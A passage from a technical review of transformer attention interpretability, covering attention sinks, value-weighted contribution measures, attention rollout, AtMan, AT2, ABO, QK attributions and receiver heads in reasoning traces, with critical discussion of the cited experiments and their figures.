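In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between value vectors and the layer's output averaged only about 0.01, so the vectors pointed against the output nearly as often as with it. Cunningham and Cirone tested how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance. Multiplying it by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than length. For the first token,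 the attention weight accounted for only 8% of the variance, while length and cosine together accounted for 73%.

### Removing the tokens that contribute most

Cunningham and Cirone then tested by ablation whether contribution weights pick out tokens that matter to the model's predictions. They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- norm-weighted attention
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output
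- the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign

Cunningham and Cirone used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts from GSM8K (school math problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). For each head, they scored every token by its average importance to itself and all later tokens. They then removed either the highest-scoring tokens (to test comprehensiveness) or the lowest-scoring ones (to test sufficiency) and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text.

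Contribution weights did best on both tests and raw attention weights did worst. Norm-weighted attention came in between, and dividing it by the output length helped only a little. Adding direction helped most. The ranking was broadly the same on both datasets. The advantage of contribution weights narrowed and the results became less stable when Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across the whole model instead of layer by layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also allowed them to remove more tokens before accuracy fell on benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ. They published these results as curves without printed values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

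In their main tests, Cunningham and Cirone did not remove attention sinks. They kept every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. They reasoned that removing sinks does so much damage that it would obscure which meaningful tokens mattered.

An appendix reports the results without this protection. Attention weights ranked the sinks as most important, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, so performance declined more gradually. The test assumes that removing important tokens should do the most damage, and by that standard attention weights identified the right tokens, although Cunningham and Cirone count the collapse against them. The main result therefore shows only that contribution weights are better at ranking tokens other than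 sinks. A sink can contribute little to a layer's output and still strongly influence the model's predictions.

The appendix also reports that the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 70.8% of the attention on average but made only 14.2% of the contribution. Its share of norm-weighted attention was 15.9%, so nearly all of the reduction came from its short value vector. (The paper gives identical numbers for the 3B model, possibly by mistake.) In the 1B model, the first token had 63.2% of the attention, 14.7% of the norm-weighted attention and 24.3% of the contribution, so including direction raised its share.

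### Why softmax produces attention sinks

A softmax head can't ignore every token, because its attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head attends to apostrophes and the text has none. If all 1,000 tokens get the same low score, each receives a weight of 0.001, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors. To add almost nothing, the head needs to put its weight on a token with a very short value vector.

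Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe such a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Of the value vectors they compared in this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the beginning-of-sequence token's was the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

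*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a simplified version of this task requires a sink. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position and zero everywhere else. If a single attention layer puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token where the output should be zero, it can get close to zero only by shrinking that token's value vector to almost nothing. The token's content is then missing when the layer has to compute the average. The layer must therefore put the weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, which has no content to lose. As the error approaches zero, the weight on that token must approach one at every unmarked position.

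In a model with several layers, Ran-Milo's proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. The proof covers one artificial task, so it doesn't show that every sink in a real model has this cause. Ran-Milo did show that softmax is responsible in this case. A layer that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, can solve the same task with no weight on the first token.

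In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in trained language models. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention weight on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% did on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means. The figure was zero when the text repeated a single token, because identical tokens have identical vectors at every position in this model and the first one no longer stands out.

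Gu and colleagues then trained small language models, with about 60 million parameters apart from their word embeddings, and changed how attention worked.

| Attention in the model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax, plus an extra learned key with a value vector of zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid weights that sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
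| Sigmoid weights with no fixed sum | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The sigmoid function converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Gu and colleagues found sinks when they made these numbers sum to one, but almost none when they left the sum free. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the fixed sum reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

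Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. Too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they examined, the beginning-of-sequence token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt.

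### Passive stores, biases and active suppressors

Researchers agree that sinks absorb attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere, but they disagree about what the sink's value vector does. In the simplest account, a sink is a passive store that adds nothing. Gu and colleagues found strong evidence that this can be enough. They added an extra key with its value vector fixed at zero, so it could contribute nothing, yet it became a sink in 73% of heads and the model performed as well as before. When they gave the extra key a long fixed value vector instead, most of the heads stopped using it and sinks returned to the first token, so attending to a sink must add little to the head's output.

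In Llama-3-8B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than average. Its key is also short, which is surprising for a token that gets such high attention scores. Gu and colleagues found that the scores are high because the key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

In a second account, sinks act as biases, which are constant vectors that the model adds regardless of the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in some tokens' vectors can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, these entries occur at the starting token and at the first period or line break. They attract attention to those tokens, and their values stay almost the same across texts. A head that attends to such a token therefore adds much the same vector every time. Sun and colleagues consider these biases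 indispensable to the models that have them. Gu and colleagues' result suggests that a model trained from the start with a zero-valued sink can do without them, at least at a small scale.

Cunningham and Cirone propose a third account, in which sinks actively suppress information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors have a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine similarity of about +0.2 with one another. If a head gives small weights to hundreds of irrelevant tokens, their contributions add up along the direction they share. The first token's value vector points against this direction and cancels some of the total.

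To test this, Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 without changing the attention weights. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. Shrinking the vector of a purely passive store should have made little difference, so the experiment is good evidence against the first account for this model. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, because removing a constant bias that later layers rely on would also raise perplexity. Their plot of one head's outputs gives more specific evidence. When they set the first token's value vector to zero, the head's weakest outputs shifted toward the direction that the other tokens share, as the suppression account predicts.

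Another part of their argument is less convincing. They approximate the length of a head's output as

$$\|o\|^2 \approx \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ is the length of the sink's vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined vector, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of the two, which is negative when they oppose each other. The output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention, and Cunningham and Cirone take this as a sign of active suppression. But the formula gives the same pattern without any opposition. With $s = 0.2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the output is shortest when the sink has 96% of the weight. With a cosine of −0.2, the figure is 93%. Opposition moves the minimum, but the minimum alone doesn't show that there is any.

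A single model can also contain more than one type of sink. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In the large model DINOv2-G, they found a group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. A second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch, which they call broadcasting.

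They then changed the sinks' value vectors and measured the effect on the model's final description of the image. Setting the short vectors to zero made little difference, but replacing them with ordinary ones was disruptive. Removing what the broadcasting sinks added, however, did change the result. Both types appear as the same bright vertical stripe in an attention map. These experiments covered image models and small artificial tasks, so they don't establish how common each type is in language models.

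### Changing only the training loss

Sinks depend on more than architecture. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same small softmax transformer with two losses, using the same data and the same three random starting points for both. Each 96-token sequence was mostly filler, with four key-value pairs hidden in it, and ended with a question about one of the keys. One loss scored only the answer, while the other also scored the model's next-token prediction at every position.

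| Loss | Attention to the first token | In the layer with the strongest sink | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 31.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |
| Answer only | 4.9% | 6.7% | 33.3% |

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective creates the sink. When a head must help predict unpredictable filler, there is often no useful token to attend to, but its attention weight still has to go somewhere. In a single preliminary run, the sink was also much weaker (9.5% against 43.8%) when they made the filler more predictable.

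The remaining 4.9% is hardly a sink. Rizwan and colleagues compare their results with about 1%, the share the first token would get if the last token attended evenly to all 96. But earlier tokens have fewer tokens to attend to, so with even attention they would give the first token a larger share. The second token, for example, would give it half. Averaged over the whole sequence, even attention would give the first token about 4.4%.

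The experiment has several weaknesses. The models had only about a million parameters, and with the full loss, the three runs gave the first token 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention, so the sink was weak in one of them. The nearly equal accuracy also means less than it seems to, since neither model did much better than the 25% a model would get by repeating any of the four values in the text.

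The attention figures also average over every position in the sequence. With the answer-only loss, most of those positions affected training only through what they passed on to the answer. Their attention may have stayed nearly even because training did little to change it, rather than because the heads were picking up useful information. The attention weights at the answer position alone would be a better test. Still, the result shows that the same architecture can reach about the same accuracy with very different attention patterns.

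Developers can also remove sinks by giving heads another way to contribute almost nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the input. Rizwan and colleagues cite its finding that the gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Qwen3-Next uses this design.

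When Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to a small model, average attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. Their gates had an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the larger model, so they mostly stayed open and the heads still needed a sink. In models where the gates do close, low attention to the first token doesn't make the other weights reliable. A head can put most of its weight on a meaningful word with a long value vector and still add almost nothing, because the gate then shrinks the result.

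## Tracing influence across heads and layers

Contribution weights and similar measures describe a single attention layer, but a model's answer depends on many layers in sequence. Each layer mixes tokens further, so later heads move mixtures rather than separate words, and feed-forward layers transform those mixtures. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that some heads and feed-forward neurons erase information that earlier layers wrote.

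Heads also serve different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini listed the lengths of a kicker's three field goals from a football report. One head in layer 19 attended to the lengths in the report, "27", "21" and "25", while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would weight them equally.

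Examining heads one by one can mislead, because several heads may share a function. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer, built from 100,000 simple features that could each draw on several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. They present this as preliminary evidence that models spread single attention functions across heads.

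### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing attention back to the input by multiplying the weights along every path through the layers. Their method, attention rollout, has three steps. It averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer, mixes the result equally with an identity matrix, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

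$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

Here $A_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer *l*, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token's vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Each row of $R$ sums to one and shows how much one final position draws on each input token.

Suppose a model with two layers reads three tokens. In layer 1, the second token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself, while the third gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, the third token gives 0.8 to the second and 0.2 to itself. After mixing in the identity matrix, the third token's row in layer 2 is (0, 0.4, 0.6), and rollout multiplies it by the matrix for layer 1:

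$$(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.6)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9\end{pmatrix} = (0.22,\ 0.24,\ 0.54)$$

The third position does not attend to the first in layer 2, but rollout assigns the first token a weight of 0.22. Of this, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 comes through the second position, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 comes through the third position itself, which attended to the first token in layer 1.

Rollout doesn't account for value vectors. If the second position had a value vector of zero in layer 2, nothing would pass through it, but the rollout score would still be 0.16. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers and assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally, although a head's output can be much shorter than the vector the model adds it to.

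Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. In the example, the three tokens get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so the first token now ranks above the second. The computation needed for flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposed a rival method combining attention with gradients, left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

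To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows how closely each attention measure's ranking of the words matched the ranking by this change (1 is a perfect match).

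| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than the plain attention weights. The plain weights of the first layer did almost as well as rollout and flow, at 0.69, presumably because each position still held mostly information about its own word. On DistilBERT, a larger model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 to 0.14 for all three measures.

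These models had no causal mask. In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout traces back to it stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first one 70% of its attention in each of 32 layers, which is close to the average Cunningham and Cirone measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Rollout would attribute about 99.9999% of the final position to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias toward early tokens and advised correcting for it before using either method on such models.

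More generally, adding layers can make rollout less informative. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements. As they multiplied more layers together, the rows of the rollout matrix became more alike. When the rows are nearly identical, rollout gives almost the same explanation for every position. Biccari and colleagues point out that this convergence is not evidence that a model has learned anything, and they don't treat rollout as a faithful account of the prediction.

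### AtMan: suppressing one token at a time

To measure a token's influence, *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every attention score directed at that token by 0.1, in all heads and layers, and runs the model again. The token's importance is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target text. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the target "fries" had a cross-entropy of 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect, with a score of 14.2.

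Because AtMan changes the running model, its scores reflect the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and all the routes between them. It needs no gradients, so it uses little more memory than ordinary text generation, but it must run the model once for each token. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds, about ten times as long as a gradient-based method. Suppressing whole paragraphs at once reduces the number of runs.

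Suppressing a single token can have little effect if another token carries the same information. This is common in images, where many patches show parts of one object. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose initial vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen token's. This helps when tokens carrying the same information have similar initial vectors, but a model could also store the same fact at positions whose initial vectors are dissimilar.

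Multiplying a token's attention score by 0.1 increases its weight if the score is negative. In the first section's example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a weight of 0.67, and scores of −1, −2 and −3 give it the same weight. If AtMan multiplies the first token's score by 0.1, its weight falls to 0.25 with the positive score but rises to 0.83 with the negative one. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score instead would lower the weight in both cases.

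Deiseroth and colleagues tested whether AtMan, applied to the language model GPT-J, highlighted the words that people had marked as the answers to questions about short passages. Its average precision was 73.7%, against 72.7% for the best gradient-based method and about 50% for two simpler ones. This test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Researchers have since turned AtMan into a training reward.

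### AT2: learning which heads to count

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses ablation once to learn how much to rely on each head, and afterwards needs only attention weights. It divides the text into sources, such as tokens or sentences, and scores each source *s* by

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar{\alpha}_h(s)$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_h(s)$ is the attention that head *h* gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the coefficient for that head. Suppose one head gives two sources weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks the second source higher, at 0.45 against 0.35. If ablation shows that only the first head's attention predicts what matters, AT2 can set the other head's coefficient near zero and reverse the ranking.

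To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 examples, which required about 64,000 runs of the model. Each ablation had a 50% chance of masking each source, and they recorded the probability that the model would still produce its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with this probability (after a transformation that suits linear models). The coefficients work for new texts, but each model needs its own set.

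They tested AT2 on two tasks:

- attributing answers to a supplied text, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets
- attributing answers to the model's own reasoning tokens and any supplied text, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on reading questions and opinion questions

One test removed the five highest-scoring sources for each answer and measured how much less likely the answer became. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sources.

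AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention, which was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as direct ablation, which needed at least 32 runs of the model to fit a separate set of scores to each answer. AT2 took less than half the time of one run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

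These tests measure the effect of removing sources, which is also what AT2 learns to predict. They show that attention weights can contain enough information to estimate influence once calibrated, but not that the weights measure influence by themselves. AT2's formula also uses only attention from the answer tokens to the sources. If information travels from a source to the question and then to the answer, AT2 can detect it only when some head's direct attention happens to follow the same pattern.

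Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 adds up separate effects and so misses interactions between tokens. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to tokens relevant to both, although it writes only one of them.

### Long prompts and attention-bias optimization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested these methods on long prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured how much of each method's total score went to the system instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. They counted everything else as irrelevant.

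Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds an adjustable number $b_i$ to every attention score directed at token *i*, using the same number in all heads and layers. It then searches for the numbers that minimize

$$-\log p(\text{answer}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(b_i)$$

The first term rewards making the answer more likely, and the second penalizes large biases with strength $\lambda$. The resulting biases are the importance scores. The search takes up to 50 to 200 steps per answer. The table shows the share of the total score that went to relevant tokens in Mistral-7B.

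| Method | 1,000-token prompt | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 10.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, every older method assigned more than 90% of its score to irrelevant text, much of it to punctuation and common words such as "the". ABO did better but still assigned about 85% to irrelevant text.

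These percentages fall partly because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. With AT2, the average relevant token scored about three times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about eight times as much at 10,000. AT2 therefore separated the two groups better in the longer prompt, even though the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens added up to most of the total. Adding up scores over long passages would mislead a user, but looking only at the highest-scoring tokens might not. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the filler has no influence because it doesn't contain the password, and did not verify this by removing the filler.

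In an ablation test, researchers deleted the tokens that each method scored lowest from long documents, then asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. ABO's advantage over AT2 appeared mainly under heavy deletion. With half the tokens gone, accuracy was 81.7% with ABO and 81.2% with AT2. With 95% gone, it was 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2, 34.1% with AtMan and about 10% with gradients.

A weakness of ABO's formula is that lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the model's output, because adding the same amount to all scores doesn't affect softmax's output. The search therefore has no natural end point, and the biases depend partly on where it starts and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues report that the results vary between runs, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization.

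A large bias also doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on a token. In one math problem, a model overlooked the word "remaining" and answered 55% instead of 60%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attention scores for that word, the model answered correctly. They did the same for 50 problems the model had misread, choosing the words by hand, and corrected 45 of the answers. Attention scores can therefore strongly influence an answer. But the model had made its original mistakes by giving those words too little influence, so the benefit of attending more to a word is different from the influence that word had on the original answer.

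### Calibration against interventions

Researchers have checked only some of these methods' scores against what happens when the model loses access to a token or attends to it differently.

| Method | Connection to interventions | Cost for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention or rollout | None | Attention weights and simple arithmetic |
| AtMan | Each score is the measured effect of weakening a token | One run per token |
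| AT2 | Coefficients fitted to random ablations | Less than one run, after about 64,000 for training |
| ABO | Scores are changes to attention that favor the answer | Up to 50–200 optimization steps |

Rollout's results can still match those of an ablation test, as they did on the verb task, but the method includes no correction for cases where they don't. AT2 does include one, but only for models and texts similar to those used in its training.

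Different interventions can also give different results. If a document states a fact twice, AtMan may score both sentences as unimportant, because the model can still use one when the other is suppressed. AT2's random ablations remove both sentences about a quarter of the time, so its training data include cases where the fact is missing. For an important conclusion about a single answer, the safest course is to choose candidate passages with a method that needs little compute, then remove them separately and together.

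### Why a head attends where it does

Even a perfect map of influence would not explain how the model selected the tokens it used. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a method called QK (query-key) attributions. They studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method first uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that approximates a token's vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Since an attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

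$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strength and direction of feature *i* at the attending token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of feature *j* at the attended token, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder consists of constant terms and whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Researchers can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of concepts raised or lowered the score. A related calculation estimates how much each head carried from one feature to another and so identifies the heads worth examining.

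Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. An attention map averaged over all heads could look much the same in both cases, although the answers are opposite. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

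Another prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally", and the model completed a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in a selected group of heads, about 3% to 10% of the total. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to a token. If so, switching off one head can make it look less important than it is.

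These experiments support the explanations for a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues had to find the relevant features partly by hand. The method explains attention scores rather than weights, so fully explaining a weight also requires the scores of competing tokens. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active at "1945". Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace how the model had recognized the correct answer, because the autoencoder's errors hid much of what came from other tokens.

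## Which reasoning steps the model attends to, and whether they matter

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and several groups have used attention to look for the few steps that the rest of the trace, or the answer, depends on. The interventions they used to check their attention maps suggest that highly attended steps tend to matter somewhat more than others, but that attention is a poor guide to how much any particular step matters, even though the maps often look convincing.

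### Receiver heads

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned to reason from R1's outputs. They chose ten math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences. A sentence's score was the mean attention it received from later sentences at least four places away, which excludes the attention that tokens give to nearby text. They then measured how unevenly each head spread its attention, using kurtosis:

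$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_s - \bar{a}}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $a_s$ is the score of sentence *s*, and $\bar{a}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all *n* sentences. The fourth power gives rare, extreme scores most of the influence. If one of 100 sentences received all of a head's attention, the kurtosis would be about 98. If 50 of them shared the attention equally and the others received none, it would be 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

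The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. The top 16 heads also attended to similar sentences. Scores from pairs of these heads had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express uncertainty (often starting with "Wait") or check earlier work. They attended little to calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

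A sentence's position also affects its score. Tokens later in a trace divide their attention among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But late sentences are also closer to the tokens that attend to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but corrected for them only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

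### Resampling and attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's effect without using attention weights. They had the model regenerate the rest of the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. Of the second set, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers.

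One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 has only three binary digits (110). In its fourteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling identified this sentence as the most important in the trace. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, missed its importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

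Across the traces, planning and uncertainty had more counterfactual importance than calculation or recalling facts, but calculations had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the number the model needs yet have little counterfactual importance if the model would nearly always have done it after making its plan. Both definitions of importance are reasonable, and receiver-head attention matches the counterfactual one better. However, it is also high for self-checking sentences, whose counterfactual importance was fairly low.

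Attention suppression tests how one sentence affects later ones. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, while keeping the text of the trace the same. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token of the later sentences. In the binary problem, suppressing the sentence expressing doubt about the model's answer of 20 noticeably changed the predictions for the later sentence that reported 19 and for the one that explained the discrepancy.

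Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences, while suppression is meant to capture only the direct effect. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

### What a correlation of 0.22 supports

Bogdan and colleagues also compared receiver-head attention with a version of resampling that measures how a sentence changes the chance of each later sentence appearing. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. The average rank correlation between a sentence's attention and its effect on later sentences was 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.30, and it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. The correlation was 0.19 when they used attention suppression to measure the effect.

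If two sentences are picked at random, a correlation of 0.22 means that the one with more attention would have the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that both measures roughly follow a bell curve. At the ends of the interval, the figures would be 56% and 60%.

This correlation supports the claim that, on average over many traces, sentences that receive more attention from these heads have somewhat larger effects. It may also justify using attention to choose which sentences to resample first, since resampling an average trace takes more than 14,000 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues recommend the attention scores mainly because they take little compute. But the correlation is too weak to establish from attention alone that a particular sentence mattered or can be ignored.

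The true link could be stronger than 0.22, because estimates from 100 continuations are noisy and noise weakens correlations. It could also be weaker, because a sentence's position may affect both the attention it receives and its influence. The 0.22 figure is for effects on later sentences, so it doesn't directly measure whether attention predicts effects on the final answer.

### Switching off the receiver heads

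In a follow-up experiment, Bogdan and colleagues ablated the receiver heads on 32 math problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer, because receiver heads are more common in late layers. The model has 1,920 heads and solved 64.1% of the problems with none ablated.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
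|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap between the two kinds was statistically significant only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads. Removing that many control heads also cut accuracy by over a third. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than the average head, but the model can work without many of them.

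The experiment also tests the heads rather than the sentences they attend to. A head with high kurtosis could be useful for what it does at ordinary tokens. A closer test would block only the receiver heads' attention to the sentences they attend to most, then block the same heads' attention to other sentences for comparison.

It is also unclear whether reasoning training creates these heads. In the distilled Qwen model, the most attended sentences received up to 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads as in the base model. The Llama model showed no such difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

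### Heads that follow the reasoning while the model writes its answer

Attention from the answer back to the reasoning bears more directly on whether the model uses its trace. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed ABO, studied this attention in three distilled R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They first replaced the whole trace with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. This lowered the models' accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by about ten percentage points, so the traces as a whole were useful.

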